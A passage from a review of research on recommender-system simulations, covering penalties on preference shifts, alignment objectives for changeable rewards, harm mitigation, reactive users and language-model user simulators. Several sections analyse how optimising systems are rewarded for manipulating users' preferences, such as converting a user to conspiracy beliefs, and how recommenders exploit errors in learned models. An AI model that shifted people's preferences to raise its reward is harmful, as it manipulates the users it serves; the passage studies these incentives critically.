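The position of the peaks also made it easy to satisfy both baselines. Initial preferences lie around 130° and natural ones drift towards 80°, so items halfway between are worth 0.91 by either standard. If the natural drift had gone to 270°, the best compromise would have been worth only 0.34 by either. Carroll and colleagues explain the sum of several standards as a way of hedging against uncertainty about what a preference shift is worth. A platform most needs that hedge when the standards disagree, but hedging sacrifices little value only when they agree.

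### How far to trust the learned model

A platform can't observe true preferences, so it would have to judge its recommenders by the learned model's estimates. The next table compares these estimates with the true values for the four long-horizon recommenders.

| Recommender | Trained on | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
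| Unpenalised | True dynamics | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised | True dynamics | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised | Learned model | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The model scores both unpenalised recommenders too high, giving one of them more than twice its true combined score. This is probably because the logs contain nothing like a recommender that pushes a user steadily in one direction for ten steps, so the model underestimates how far the user's preferences will shift. It also underestimates how much engagement the recommenders gain from these shifts. For the recommenders trained on true dynamics, the penalty reduces engagement by 30 per cent, but the model predicts a reduction of only 3 per cent.

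The estimates place both penalised recommenders far above both unpenalised ones, but they reverse the order of the two penalised ones, even though Carroll and colleagues stress that the estimates keep the recommenders in the right order. The model gives a higher score to the one trained on the model itself, 15.15 to 14.87, while the other is better for the true users. The difference is small, but it points to a familiar problem in which a recommender trained against an imperfect model learns to exploit that model's errors, and the same model then can't detect them. The platform would need fresh data from real users to do so.

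Carroll and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong choice model by giving the network a false version of how $\beta$ varies around the circle. Its predictions of the next preferences were still close to those of an exact calculation with full knowledge of the dynamics. Larger errors in $\beta$ worsened these predictions, but they also worsened the network's predictions of choices, which a platform can check. The platform could therefore try several choice models and keep the one that predicts choices best.

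This result is encouraging but limited. The false model had the right form but the wrong parameter values. The test couldn't show what happens when a choice model wrongly ignores boredom or the position of items on the list, because neither affects the simulated users. It also covered only predictions, not how a penalised recommender would behave if trained with the false model. The penalty relies on counterfactual preferences, which the network generally estimated less well than other preferences.

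Carroll and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict how preferences develop under random recommendations, and its forecast resembled the true development. But 40 per cent of the logged slates had exactly the even mix that the random recommender shows. They chose these logs to represent a platform whose past recommenders resembled the safe one. The model would have to extrapolate much further from the logs of a platform that has always optimised for clicks. Carroll and colleagues expect that modelling real users would take much more, and more varied, data because people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users don't have.

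### A random feed as the standard

Random recommendations remove the recommender's objective from the baseline, but they still influence people. In this simulator, they move users' preferences from 130° towards 80°. The natural baseline would therefore penalise a recommender that kept a user's preferences at 130°, even if it gave her perfect matches. Those matches would score 1 by her initial preferences but only 0.64 by the preferences of someone who had reached 80°.

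On a real platform, a random feed would also reproduce the make-up of the catalogue. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* draws on mere-exposure research about advertising and audiovisual content, including a finding that each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Suppose that familiarity with one film carries over to others in its genre and the effect doesn't fade. Twenty random films from a catalogue with three times as many thrillers as documentaries would then raise a user's liking for thrillers by 3 points and for documentaries by 1. "Natural" preferences would lean towards whatever the studios had produced most of. (The effect is sensitive to presentation: exposure that drew attention to a product's unfamiliarity added only 0.03 points.)

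The penalty also applies to welcome changes, so *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* proposes that the system learn which changes its users want. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They propose treating a large distance from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate. This works when a person reviews a recommender before its release, but penalised training applies the penalty automatically, even when the subscriber is learning to enjoy opera.

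### Whose judgement should count

Two years later, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the standard model of sequential decisions so that a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change over time and an AI system can influence it. The paper compares eight answers to the question of which of the person's evaluations the system should maximise, and links one of them to the natural baseline from 2022.

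| Objective | Which preferences judge each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Rewards winning the person over by any means |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock them in, even if the person becomes unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still push people off it |
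| Constrained real-time reward | The present ones, which must develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present ones, one step at a time | Can still favour influence, as with clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

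In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then values each later one at 100. Three theories give a total real-time reward of 100, so a long-horizon system that maximises this reward converts him. The same three are worth −300 under the initial-reward objective, which uses his original preferences throughout. But if Bob is already a believer when the system starts, this objective leads the system to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind.

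The natural baseline fails in another example, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one (−10 per step). Left alone, he would keep wanting to be a poet without becoming one. A system that evaluates outcomes by those natural preferences will therefore push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is. The negative distance in the 2022 results resembles a mild form of this, since that recommender also served preferences its users no longer had.

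ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. For a policy $\pi$ and every set of preferences $\theta$ that the person could come to have, it requires

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total value by those preferences and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved by one standard without getting worse by another. This allows influence that every version of the person would approve of. In Bob's case, his original self objects to any conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes.

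It isn't obvious what inaction means for a recommender. It could be an empty page, a list in date order or a random feed, and each would affect the user differently. Carroll and colleagues assume that a do-nothing action exists but admit that it is hard to define in practice. They also assume that the system has an accurate model of how preferences change, so none of the eight problems comes from bad estimates, and a better user model would not solve them.

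They also show that retelling an example with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, which suggests that no formula using only those numbers can determine whether influence is desirable. They conclude that designers have to choose between adding value cautiously, at the risk of often doing nothing, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up that choice. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, a weakness its inventors had already noted. (They also say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but it always passes only the first test. It fails the second if another policy is at least as good by every standard and better by one.) They would let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit is that the total disagreement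 over time between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values must stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Another depends on whether she would endorse the whole course of events when looking back with her final preferences.

Bob would pass that last test once converted, so the test could protect him only alongside a limit on the influence itself. Kanwal and Tran sketch the mathematics, but designers would still have to choose $\varepsilon$.

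### Penalising harm instead of change

If a designer can name the outcome to avoid, a baseline for preferences may be unnecessary. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, simulate a recommender that never shows harmful items, though users can find them elsewhere. A user either clicks on a recommendation or rejects the list and picks something from the whole range of content, including the harmful part. If $p_{\text{click}}$ is the probability of a click and $q$ the share of her own picks that are harmful, the probability of harm is $(1-p_{\text{click}})\,q$. Subtracting this with a weight $\lambda$ gives the objective

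$$p_{\text{click}} - \lambda(1-p_{\text{click}})\,q = (1+\lambda q)\,p_{\text{click}} - \lambda q.$$

With fixed preferences, $q$ is constant, and the best policy is to maximise clicks no matter how large $\lambda$ is. A platform could add a harm penalty to its objective and believe it had dealt with the problem, even though its recommendations had not changed.

The penalty has an effect only if the recommender takes into account that its choices change $q$. In the simulation, a user's profile moves towards each item she consumes, while her inherent tastes pull it back. The obvious approach is to alternate between finding the best list for the present profile and calculating the profile that results from that list. Chee and colleagues prove that this can be arbitrarily bad. The first step treats the profile as fixed, so it ignores $\lambda$, and therefore so does the whole procedure. They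 instead calculate how a small change in the recommendations would alter the user's eventual stable profile, and use the result to improve the policy.

They tested this on MovieLens data for five genres, with 100 films and 100 users in each. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on IMDb, a film database, rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence. For science fiction, the probability of harm was 5.4 per cent under a policy that treated preferences as fixed and 3.7 per cent under the new one, while clicks rose from 75 to 81 per cent. The new policy also reduced harm and increased clicks in the other four genres by the same comparison. (The paper states that it beat every competitor on both measures, but in fantasy the alternating procedure got slightly more clicks with the same level of harm.)

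The policy achieves this by changing users' preferences. It mostly recommends films that resemble the average harmless film, which draws users' profiles in that direction. The simulation makes this easy because harmless films attract users twice as strongly as harmful ones. A penalty on distance from initial preferences could count against this policy, even though many parents would approve of the change.

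In this model, random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues use as a safe baseline, were the most dangerous option in all five genres, with a 12.9 per cent probability of harm in science fiction. Users rejected the unappealing lists and looked for something themselves.

### Users who hold back

Users are best placed to know which changes are unwelcome, and they can act without waiting for the platform. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who know that content influences them and decide how much of it to consume. They compare a fixed level of consumption with two reactive policies, one that reduces consumption over time and one that adapts the reduction. They show mathematically that reactive users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions and still benefit from the platform. *Reactive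 Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly models social network users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to stay close to their innate preferences.

Here the user sets the baseline herself, so nobody has to estimate it. But she has to notice that she is changing, which may be difficult if the change is gradual. Her restraint would also introduce errors into the learned model. If the film subscriber skips a thriller because she has been watching too many, a choice model that treats every choice as a sign of present taste will underestimate how much she likes thrillers.

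## Mixing in other content when the simulated users are language models

In most of these simulations, users follow rules that researchers wrote. Some researchers now use language models instead, giving the model a description of a person and asking what that person would do next. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes RecAgent, an early simulator of this kind. The researchers used it to test whether adding random films or new friends could widen recommendations that had begun to narrow. Few later studies have tested a remedy on users simulated by language models.

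### How a language model plays a user

RecAgent gives each simulated user a profile with a name, age, occupation, personality traits and favourite genres. A memory module compresses each event into a sentence and moves it to long-term memory once enough similar events have occurred. The language model also draws general conclusions from these memories, such as that the user is curious and seeks out mind-bending films.

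When an agent opens the film service, the program writes a prompt containing the relevant parts of the agent's profile and memory, along with five recommended films and their descriptions. The prompt asks for one of four actions: watch one of the films, see the next page, search for a title or leave. Agents can also chat with friends or post messages, which then become memories. The researchers ask agents to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

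The language model replaces both the choice model and the preference dynamics. Researchers no longer have to decide how strongly a film's position affects choices or how quickly a taste grows, but they also don't know the rules the simulated users follow. Carroll and colleagues could calculate how far their users' preferences had moved because each user had a vector of preferences. A language model agent has no such vector, so researchers can only observe its choices or ask it questions.

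Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated short-video users in *SimTok*. After one video about Soviet leaders, an agent interested in history skipped the next history video because it wasn't about Soviet leaders. The researchers consider this a realistic development of interests. It is also a very fast preference shift that nobody programmed, and a differently worded prompt might not have produced it.

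### Random films and new friends

Wang and colleagues ran 50 agents for 50 rounds, with only a few active in each round. A matrix factorization recommender retrained after every round on the films that agents had found through recommendations or searches. The measure of narrowing was the entropy of the recommended categories, averaged over users:

$$E = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\sum_{c} f_{u,c}\ln f_{u,c},$$

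where $f_{u,c}$ is the share of category $c$ in the recommendations to user $u$. Entropy began to decline after about five rounds and ended 8.5 per cent below its peak.

From round 20, the researchers tried two remedies. One replaced one of the five recommended films with a random film in every round, and the other gave each agent a new friend with different interests. Both increased entropy, the random film more than the new friend, and combining them increased it most. Inserting a random film in every round led to 15.3 per cent higher entropy than doing so every fifth round. Replacing three films increased entropy by 30.8 per cent compared with replacing one, and replacing all five increased it by 52.6 per cent.

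The agents' satisfaction fell as random films appeared more often or in larger numbers. The paper shows this only in small plots, so it is hard to tell how much satisfaction fell for each gain in variety.

Much of the gain from random films occurs because the entropy measure includes the inserted films. A list of five thrillers has an entropy of 0, and swapping one for a comedy raises it to 0.50 even if no agent watches it. The result for new friends is more informative because adding a friend does not change the list directly. Entropy could increase only if agents watched different films and the recommender learned from those choices.

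### Four later tests

In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) also inserted random items, but measured how much users could widen their recommendations through their own efforts. Sukiennik and colleagues varied which videos were offered first and how much weight different reactions had in training. The other two tests simulated social media. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried six changes to a platform, including showing users more posts from political opponents. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added verified news.

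| Study | Language model | Agents | Length | How behaviour affects later recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 8 rounds | The recommender retrains every round |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | Not named | 20 | Repeated lists of 5 videos | The recommender retrains on weighted reactions |
| Larooij and Törnberg | GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 10,000 steps, about 20 per agent | Follows and reposts determine which posts spread |
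| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 13,835 | 20 steps | No effect, because feeds are random samples |

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation twice with the same agents, prompting them in one run to broaden their horizons and watch some films outside their tastes, and in the other to rely on the recommender. The "bubble escape potential" is the number of categories recommended to the exploring agents divided by the number recommended to the passive ones. This ratio fell to its lowest point when random items replaced 30 per cent of the list, returned to its original level at about 70 per cent, and then rose further. Feng and colleagues conclude that mild randomness doesn't help.

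That conclusion depends on the measure, because the ratio can fall while everyone's recommendations become more varied. For example, if exploring agents see ten categories and passive ones see eight, the ratio is 1.25, and it falls to 1.20 when random items add two categories for each group. The finding is therefore compatible with RecAgent's.

The ratio also seems to depend on more than the recommender. A completely random recommender ignores behaviour, so its ratio should be 1, but the paper reports 1.35. The exploring agents had the highest activity setting, so they presumably looked through more pages and saw more categories. Randomness reduced accuracy in this test. A random recommender placed the film that a user had really watched next among its top 20 in 0.1 per cent of cases, compared with 25.7 per cent for TiCoSeRec, one of the two recommenders to which Feng and colleagues added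 randomness.

In SimTok, each agent had three stated interests, and by default half of the first videos matched them. Reducing that share to a quarter increased variety and kept satisfaction (the share of videos that received a positive reaction) high. Raising it to 100 per cent produced the most variety by the end but lowered satisfaction. This last result conflicts with the paper's explanation that a looser match leaves more room for discovery.

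Sukiennik and colleagues also gave comments and saves more weight than views and penalised skipped videos, which increased variety without reducing satisfaction. But 20 agents watching five videos each produce only 100 reactions per round, so differences between settings could be due to chance.

### Opposing views and news

In the simulation by Larooij and Törnberg, each agent saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from other accounts. The feed interventions changed only the posts from other accounts. Without intervention, about 8 per cent of follows crossed party lines. Boosting posts from political opponents had little effect on this share or any other outcome, because agents still engaged mostly with people who shared their views.

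Promoting posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning raised the share of cross-party follows to about 13 per cent, the largest increase of the six interventions. It also weakened the link between extreme views and popularity. However, attention became slightly more concentrated on a few posts, and agents accepted 64 per cent of opportunities to follow someone, down from 74 per cent.

Showing the five outside posts in date order spread attention much more evenly, and the Gini index for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But extreme users gained influence relative to moderate ones. The agents reposted about as often as before, although Larooij and Törnberg note that chronological feeds often reduce engagement among real users. Their simulation couldn't show people leaving, because the program determines how often each agent takes part by selecting one at random at every step.

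*Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024) found that agents interacted less when recommendations were random than when they matched the agents' preferences. With random recommendations, agents published their own posts about 90 per cent of the time and seldom reshared anyone else's.

Li and colleagues gave each agent a feed of 40 posts and measured what share of its likes, comments, reposts and follows went to news. The share was 1.1 per cent without intervention, 7.6 per cent with two added news posts and 12.0 per cent with four. Displaying two news posts as if celebrities had written them raised the share to 15.0 per cent. Moving two news posts to the first and third positions had the largest effect, raising it to 40.8 per cent.

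The extra engagement with news apparently replaced almost no engagement with other posts. Combining these shares with the paper's estimates of news actions gives roughly 2.5 actions per step without intervention and 4.0 with news near the top, and nearly all of the difference is news. A person with ten minutes would probably have to skip something else, but an agent processes all 40 posts in one prompt and has no such time limit.

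Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news posts with the results of a field experiment on people by Yu and colleagues (2024). The effects went in the same direction and were of similar size relative to the amount of added news, although the field experiment measured news watching instead of likes and comments. This agreement supports the results for added posts but not the much larger effect of position. The simulated feeds never adapted to what agents did, so the simulation can't show whether a recommender would learn to show more news after the intervention ended.

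Larger simulations of the full loop don't fill this gap. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) retrained recommenders for 15 cycles on the choices of 4,905 agents buying office products and 19,412 buying toys, all simulated with Qwen3-8B. They compared two conventional recommenders with two that generate each item as a sequence of codes. Among the office shoppers, different users' lists were less alike under the code-based recommenders, with average Jaccard indices of 0.06 and 0.11, than under the conventional ones, with 0.14 and 0.22. Exposure became more concentrated on popular products under all four. Yang and colleagues did not test any remedy designed to increase diversity, and they ran each setting only once.

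### Do agents choose as people do?

Wang and colleagues mixed the last films watched by 20 real MovieLens users with other films, then asked agents with those users' histories to pick them out. The agents did about 68 per cent better than the best older simulator and 8 per cent worse than people who were also guessing what someone else had watched. In a similar test by Feng and colleagues, agents were right 68 per cent of the time. Other figures in that paper imply that about half of the items were correct answers, so random guessing would have scored around 50 per cent.

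These tests cover single choices, but the remedies work over many rounds. Human judges initially scored the conversations between RecAgent's agents mostly above 4 out of 5 for believability. After 15 rounds, every score was below 4, possibly because the agents' memories had become too full. The remedies began only in round 20, and the new-friend remedy depends on these conversations.

Agents also tend to be too generous. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 78 per cent of the agents' ratings were four or five stars, compared with 57 per cent for real MovieLens users. Agents gave one star only 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found the same tendency outside recommendation. It compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who used AI assistants for set tasks. The simulated users were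 too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did.

Telling agents to be less patient may not fix this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a Google study of clothes shopping in which the prompt told simulated customers to quit if they became too annoyed, but they still behaved unrealistically. If agents tolerate almost anything, a simulation will underestimate how much satisfaction a platform loses by adding random content. Agents can also be too impatient. *SimUSER* (2025) criticises Agent4Rec, the simulator whose prompts Feng and colleagues adapted, because its agents tend to leave early and rate similar items inconsistently.

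Another bias comes from what the language model already knows. In RecAgent's sample prompts, an agent searches for *Interstellar*, a film from 2014, and the service returns only films from 2000 or earlier. The agent then searches for *Inception*, from 2010. In a sample conversation, another agent claims to have watched *Interstellar* on the service. All agents share a language model, so they may converge on the same famous films without any influence from the recommender. A researcher could mistake this for homogenization caused by the feedback loop.

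A profile may also influence an agent less than its designers intend. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents' persona descriptions did not help predict what they engaged with. Simple popularity rules worked better than methods that learned each agent's preferences. Those agents were not trying to imitate particular people, so the result may not carry over to RecAgent. If it does, a remedy that depends on differences in taste would be hard to test with such users.

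Little is known about whether the remedies' effects depend on the choice of language model. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with two other models, but they tested those models only on the unmodified platform, without the interventions. Wang and colleagues warn that their prompts may need changes even for a switch between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The case for using them anyway

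Most supporters don't claim that agents can replace people. Li and colleagues use them to decide which interventions are worth an expensive human trial, and cite research in which agents reproduced 76 per cent of experimental findings in marketing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulator against real behaviour, and ask readers to trust its comparisons between recommenders but not the absolute amount of narrowing. Both uses are sound only if the agents' errors affect every option about equally. A bias towards posts at the top of a prompt, for example, would favour upranking over every other way to promote news.

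Other researchers try to make the agents more accurate. *SimUSER* compares its agents with the results of 55 online experiments on real users and presents them as a cheaper way to predict engagement. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes language models on real feedback from recommender systems and reports that they match users' preferences significantly better. *PolicySim* (2026) also trains its agents instead of relying on prompts, and uses a bandit algorithm to learn which interventions a platform should apply.

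Training simulated users on real feedback should reduce errors such as inflated ratings, but it also teaches them the bias that the feedback loop created in that data. An agent trained to reproduce the film subscriber's lopsided log would be more likely to ignore documentaries, so the simulation would underestimate how well she might respond if a remedy added some to her list.

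## How the results change with the simulator's assumptions

If simulated users ignore documentaries more than real people would, the simulation underestimates any remedy that recommends documentaries. Other assumptions about users can determine whether a remedy helps or harms. Random exploration is the simplest example, because calculating its effect on clicks takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

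### An illustration with two items

In an invented example, a service has two items, A and B. Users click on A 60 per cent of the times it is shown and on B 50 per cent of the times it is shown. Without exploration, the service always shows A. With exploration, it picks an item at random in 20 per cent of displays and shows A in the rest. Half of the random picks are A, so A fills 90 per cent of displays and B fills 10 per cent.

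If tastes are fixed, exploration yields 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59 clicks per display, compared with 0.6 from always showing A. If users come to like what they see more, and each item's click rate rises by 0.2 times its share of displays, always showing A yields 0.8. With exploration, A's rate is 0.78 and B's is 0.52, which gives 0.754 clicks per display. If users get bored instead and the rates fall by the same amounts, always showing A yields 0.4, while exploration yields 0.426, with rates of 0.42 for A and 0.48 for B.

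| Users' tastes | Always A | 20% random | Change in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.600 | 0.590 | −1.7% |
| Self-reinforcing | 0.800 | 0.754 | −5.8% |
| Satiating | 0.400 | 0.426 | +6.5% |

The gain in the last row also depends on the assumption that the service keeps favouring A after users have tired of it. A service that tracked current click rates would switch to B whenever B did better. A's share would settle at 75 per cent, where both rates are 0.45. This would bring 12.5 per cent more clicks than always showing A, without any random displays. When exploration is compared with a recommender that never updates, it therefore gets credit for a gain that ordinary retraining would also bring.

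When tastes are self-reinforcing, the result also depends on whether the service starts with A or B. If it starts with B, B's rate climbs to 0.7 while A's stays at 0.6, so the service keeps favouring B even though A could have reached 0.8. Making 20 per cent of displays random doesn't correct this, because B still leads by 0.68 to 0.62. A overtakes B only when more than half of the displays are random.

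Tastes also take time to change. If a run ended before the click rates changed, the loss from exploration would be 1.7 per cent under all three assumptions.

### Which assumptions researchers have changed

The next table shows how the remedies performed when researchers changed one of five assumptions, either within a study or between related studies. "Held" means the remedy kept its main benefit after the change, "failed" means it lost that benefit, and "untested" means researchers have tested the remedy under only one version of the assumption.

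| Remedy | How tastes change | How users choose | Growing catalogue | Users can leave | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration, including UCB | Failed | Untested | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Re-ranking with xQuAD or calibration | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Held |
| Propensity weighting | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Held |
| Limits on repeated exposure | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed | Held |
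| Context swapping | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed |
| Path-specific objectives | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Penalties on preference shifts | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Outside content for language-model users | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Thirty of the 40 cells are untested. Random exploration has the most failures partly because researchers have tried it in the most settings, so an untested remedy should not rank above it just because it has fewer failures.

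Jiang and colleagues concluded that the best remedies they found were continuous random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least linearly. That advice suits users whose interests reinforce themselves. Even for those users, random display only slowed the drift when the catalogue was fixed, and noise made the Oracle worse. UCB also did badly in the Kuaishou simulation, where repetition drove users away.

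Limits on repeated exposure worked well or badly depending on when users quit. CIRS lost its lead when users were extremely picky, and DORL lost its lead on datasets where repetition was easy to avoid. Context swapping passed its unit tests but failed in the news simulator, where interests reinforce themselves. In the longer rerun, it slowed the drift at first but increased it later.

Three of the four cells marked "held" concern the length of the run, but the lengths are not comparable. Re-ranking still worked after 50 rounds of retraining, though it had little effect on sparse data. CIRS kept its advantage whether sessions could last 30 rounds or 100, but each round was a single video and the recommender was not retrained between rounds. The benefit of propensity weighting held only for accuracy. Its effect on homogenization changed direction between two simulators, which differ in too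 many ways to tell which assumption was responsible.

### Choosing from a list

No remedy in the table has been tested under more than one choice model. Carroll and colleagues came closest with their false choice model, but they tested only its predictions. This matters because, according to *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2020 that switching between standard choice models significantly changes a simulation's predictions about diversity.

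*Recommendation System Simulations* (Chaney, 2021) reviews how simulations model users' choices. In some, users consider items one by one and revise their beliefs as they go. In others, they rate everything the recommender shows them, and one study stated only that users select a subset. Chaney wants researchers to state their choice models explicitly and to adopt standard ones from economics and marketing, where decades of criticism and use on real purchases have tested them.

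One model of user choice is the multinomial logit, a close relative of the model that Carroll and colleagues used. In a second model, satisficing, the user goes down the list and takes the first item that is good enough. In a third, the user keeps a short list of candidates and adds an item only if the expected improvement is worth the effort of finding and considering it. Chaney suspects that satisficing may suit recommender simulations best because it is simple, though she calls this view anecdotal.

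The results of the fifty-round test of re-ranking would change considerably if users satisficed, reading from the top of the list and picking the first item they found good enough. In the test, six long-tail items in a list of 30 got 20 per cent of the picks wherever they were placed. If a satisficing user found each item good enough with a probability of 0.3, she would pick one of the six with a probability of $1-0.7^6$, or 88 per cent, when they came first. When they came last, she would reach them in only about one in 5,000 lists. A re-ranker's effect on the next round's training data would then depend mostly on where it put the long-tail items.

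Chaney also objects that simulated users often have no alternative to the recommender, as in the fifty-round test. She cites an observational study estimating that at least 75 per cent of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. Simulations that give users no alternative could therefore greatly exaggerate the effects of recommenders and remedies.

### Following the loop over time

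Simulations can include alternative assumptions by varying the adoption rate, or how often users pick from the recommender's list. Barlacchi and partly overlapping groups of co-authors did this in two studies of the "diversity paradox", where recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's overall consumption less varied. Neither study tests a remedy, but together they show that a measurement taken at one moment can easily mislead.

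In the first study, Barlacchi and colleagues tested seven recommenders on the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, varying the adoption rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Customers who ignored the recommender chose from a set that was 40 per cent generally popular products, 40 per cent products from their own history and 20 per cent products they had never bought. The recommenders retrained every month for two simulated years.

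The researchers then used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each customer spread their purchases. At the end of the run, the average index was between 11 per cent (LightGCN, a graph-based recommender) and 35 per cent (NeuMF) lower with full adoption than with none. Individuals therefore seemed to buy more varied products, but demand across the whole population became more concentrated under most of the recommenders.

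The follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, covers 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, who listened to 9,254 artists between them. It tests eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs of each combination. At the end of two years, individual consumption was again more varied at high adoption rates, slightly on Amazon and clearly on Last.fm. But when the researchers followed each adoption rate month by month, individual diversity fell throughout, in both datasets and under every recommender. They conclude that the gain in the end-of-run comparison is "illusory".

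That goes further than their results support. They report the fall at all adoption rates, including zero, where recommendations influence no one, and they report that the curves have similar shapes and differ mainly in where they start. Suppose the average Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.50 without recommendations and from 0.30 to 0.40 with them. Consumption narrows in both cases, but people who follow recommendations have more varied consumption in every month. The recommender's effect is the gap between the curves, which doesn't shrink in this example.

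Part of the narrowing may come from how it was measured. For example, a customer who buys coffee three times as often as tea could have a Gini index of 0 after one purchase of each and 0.25 after 75 purchases of coffee and 25 of tea, although her habits have not changed. If the researchers calculated the index from each person's whole history, as their description suggests, some increase over time is automatic.

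The index also covers only the items a person has consumed. Someone who buys two products five times each scores 0, the most even result possible. Someone who buys two products four times each and two others once each scores 0.30, so she counts as less diverse even though she bought twice as many different things. The researchers warn against reading too much into one such result. On Last.fm, a recommender called SpectralCF lowered the individual index, but mainly because people spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

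The evidence that recommendations concentrate demand across the population is stronger, at least for Amazon. There, higher adoption made concentration rise faster at first, so the curves differ in shape as well as starting level. Under SpectralCF, the Gini index for the whole catalogue ended at 0.71 without adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, the adoption rate made little difference to this index.

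Even on Amazon data, the two studies differ on how much more alike users become. SpectralCF and the factorization method BPR increased the overlap between users moderately in the first study and more than doubled it in the second. Between the studies, the researchers changed the period, the selection of customers and the retraining schedule. The recommenders in the first study trained on the latest four months, while those in the second trained on all earlier data for the first year, then on the latest twelve months plus the original data. Any of these changes could explain the difference, and researchers seldom vary the retraining schedule when they test their assumptions.

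To evaluate a remedy, researchers need to compare runs with and without it at several points in time. A single comparison at the end cannot show whether the benefit is growing or disappearing. If researchers follow only the treated run, they may blame the remedy for narrowing that would have happened anyway.

### One word for several quantities

Comparing remedies between studies is harder still, because researchers use the same words for different quantities. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues examined four simulations of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Chaney's team measured the overlap between pairs of users. Mansoury's team compared users' current mix of genres with their earlier mix, and women's mix with men's. Jiang's team tracked how far one person's interests had moved, and Aridor's team measured the distance between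 one person's successive choices.

The studies also appear to disagree about the cause. The first two attribute it to the recommender, and the other two to users' own preferences and behaviour. Aridor's team found that recommendations could prevent a person's choices from narrowing while still making people more alike, as measured by the overlap between users. Chaney's team also found this increase in similarity. Winecoff and colleagues point out that the four simulations also differ in their items, user behaviour and recommenders, so nobody can trace the disagreement to a single assumption.

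A replication of the experiment by Chaney's team showed how sensitive such results are to the way users are paired. The replication at first paired users with the most similar true preferences, while the original measure pairs them by the recommender's estimate of their similarity. The two versions differ in one line of code out of hundreds. Recommenders homogenize users more than ideal recommendations do under the original pairing, but matrix factorization and content filtering homogenize them less than ideal recommendations do when users are paired by true preferences.

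A plausible explanation is that an ideal recommender would find many of the same items for two people with the same tastes, while an imperfect one would miss some of them. Low overlap between users with the same true preferences can therefore be a sign of bad recommendations. An intervention that reduces this overlap may show them a wider range of items, or it may just make their recommendations worse.

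Published descriptions often leave out details that affect the outcome. The same Princeton group spent months replicating two simulations and held meetings about what single sentences meant. They could not tell, for example, whether a new item inserted at random in the Chaney team's experiment stayed in the user's list. Lucherini and colleagues add that papers rarely explain how researchers checked their code, although a mistake may produce wrong results without an error message.

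### Shared simulators

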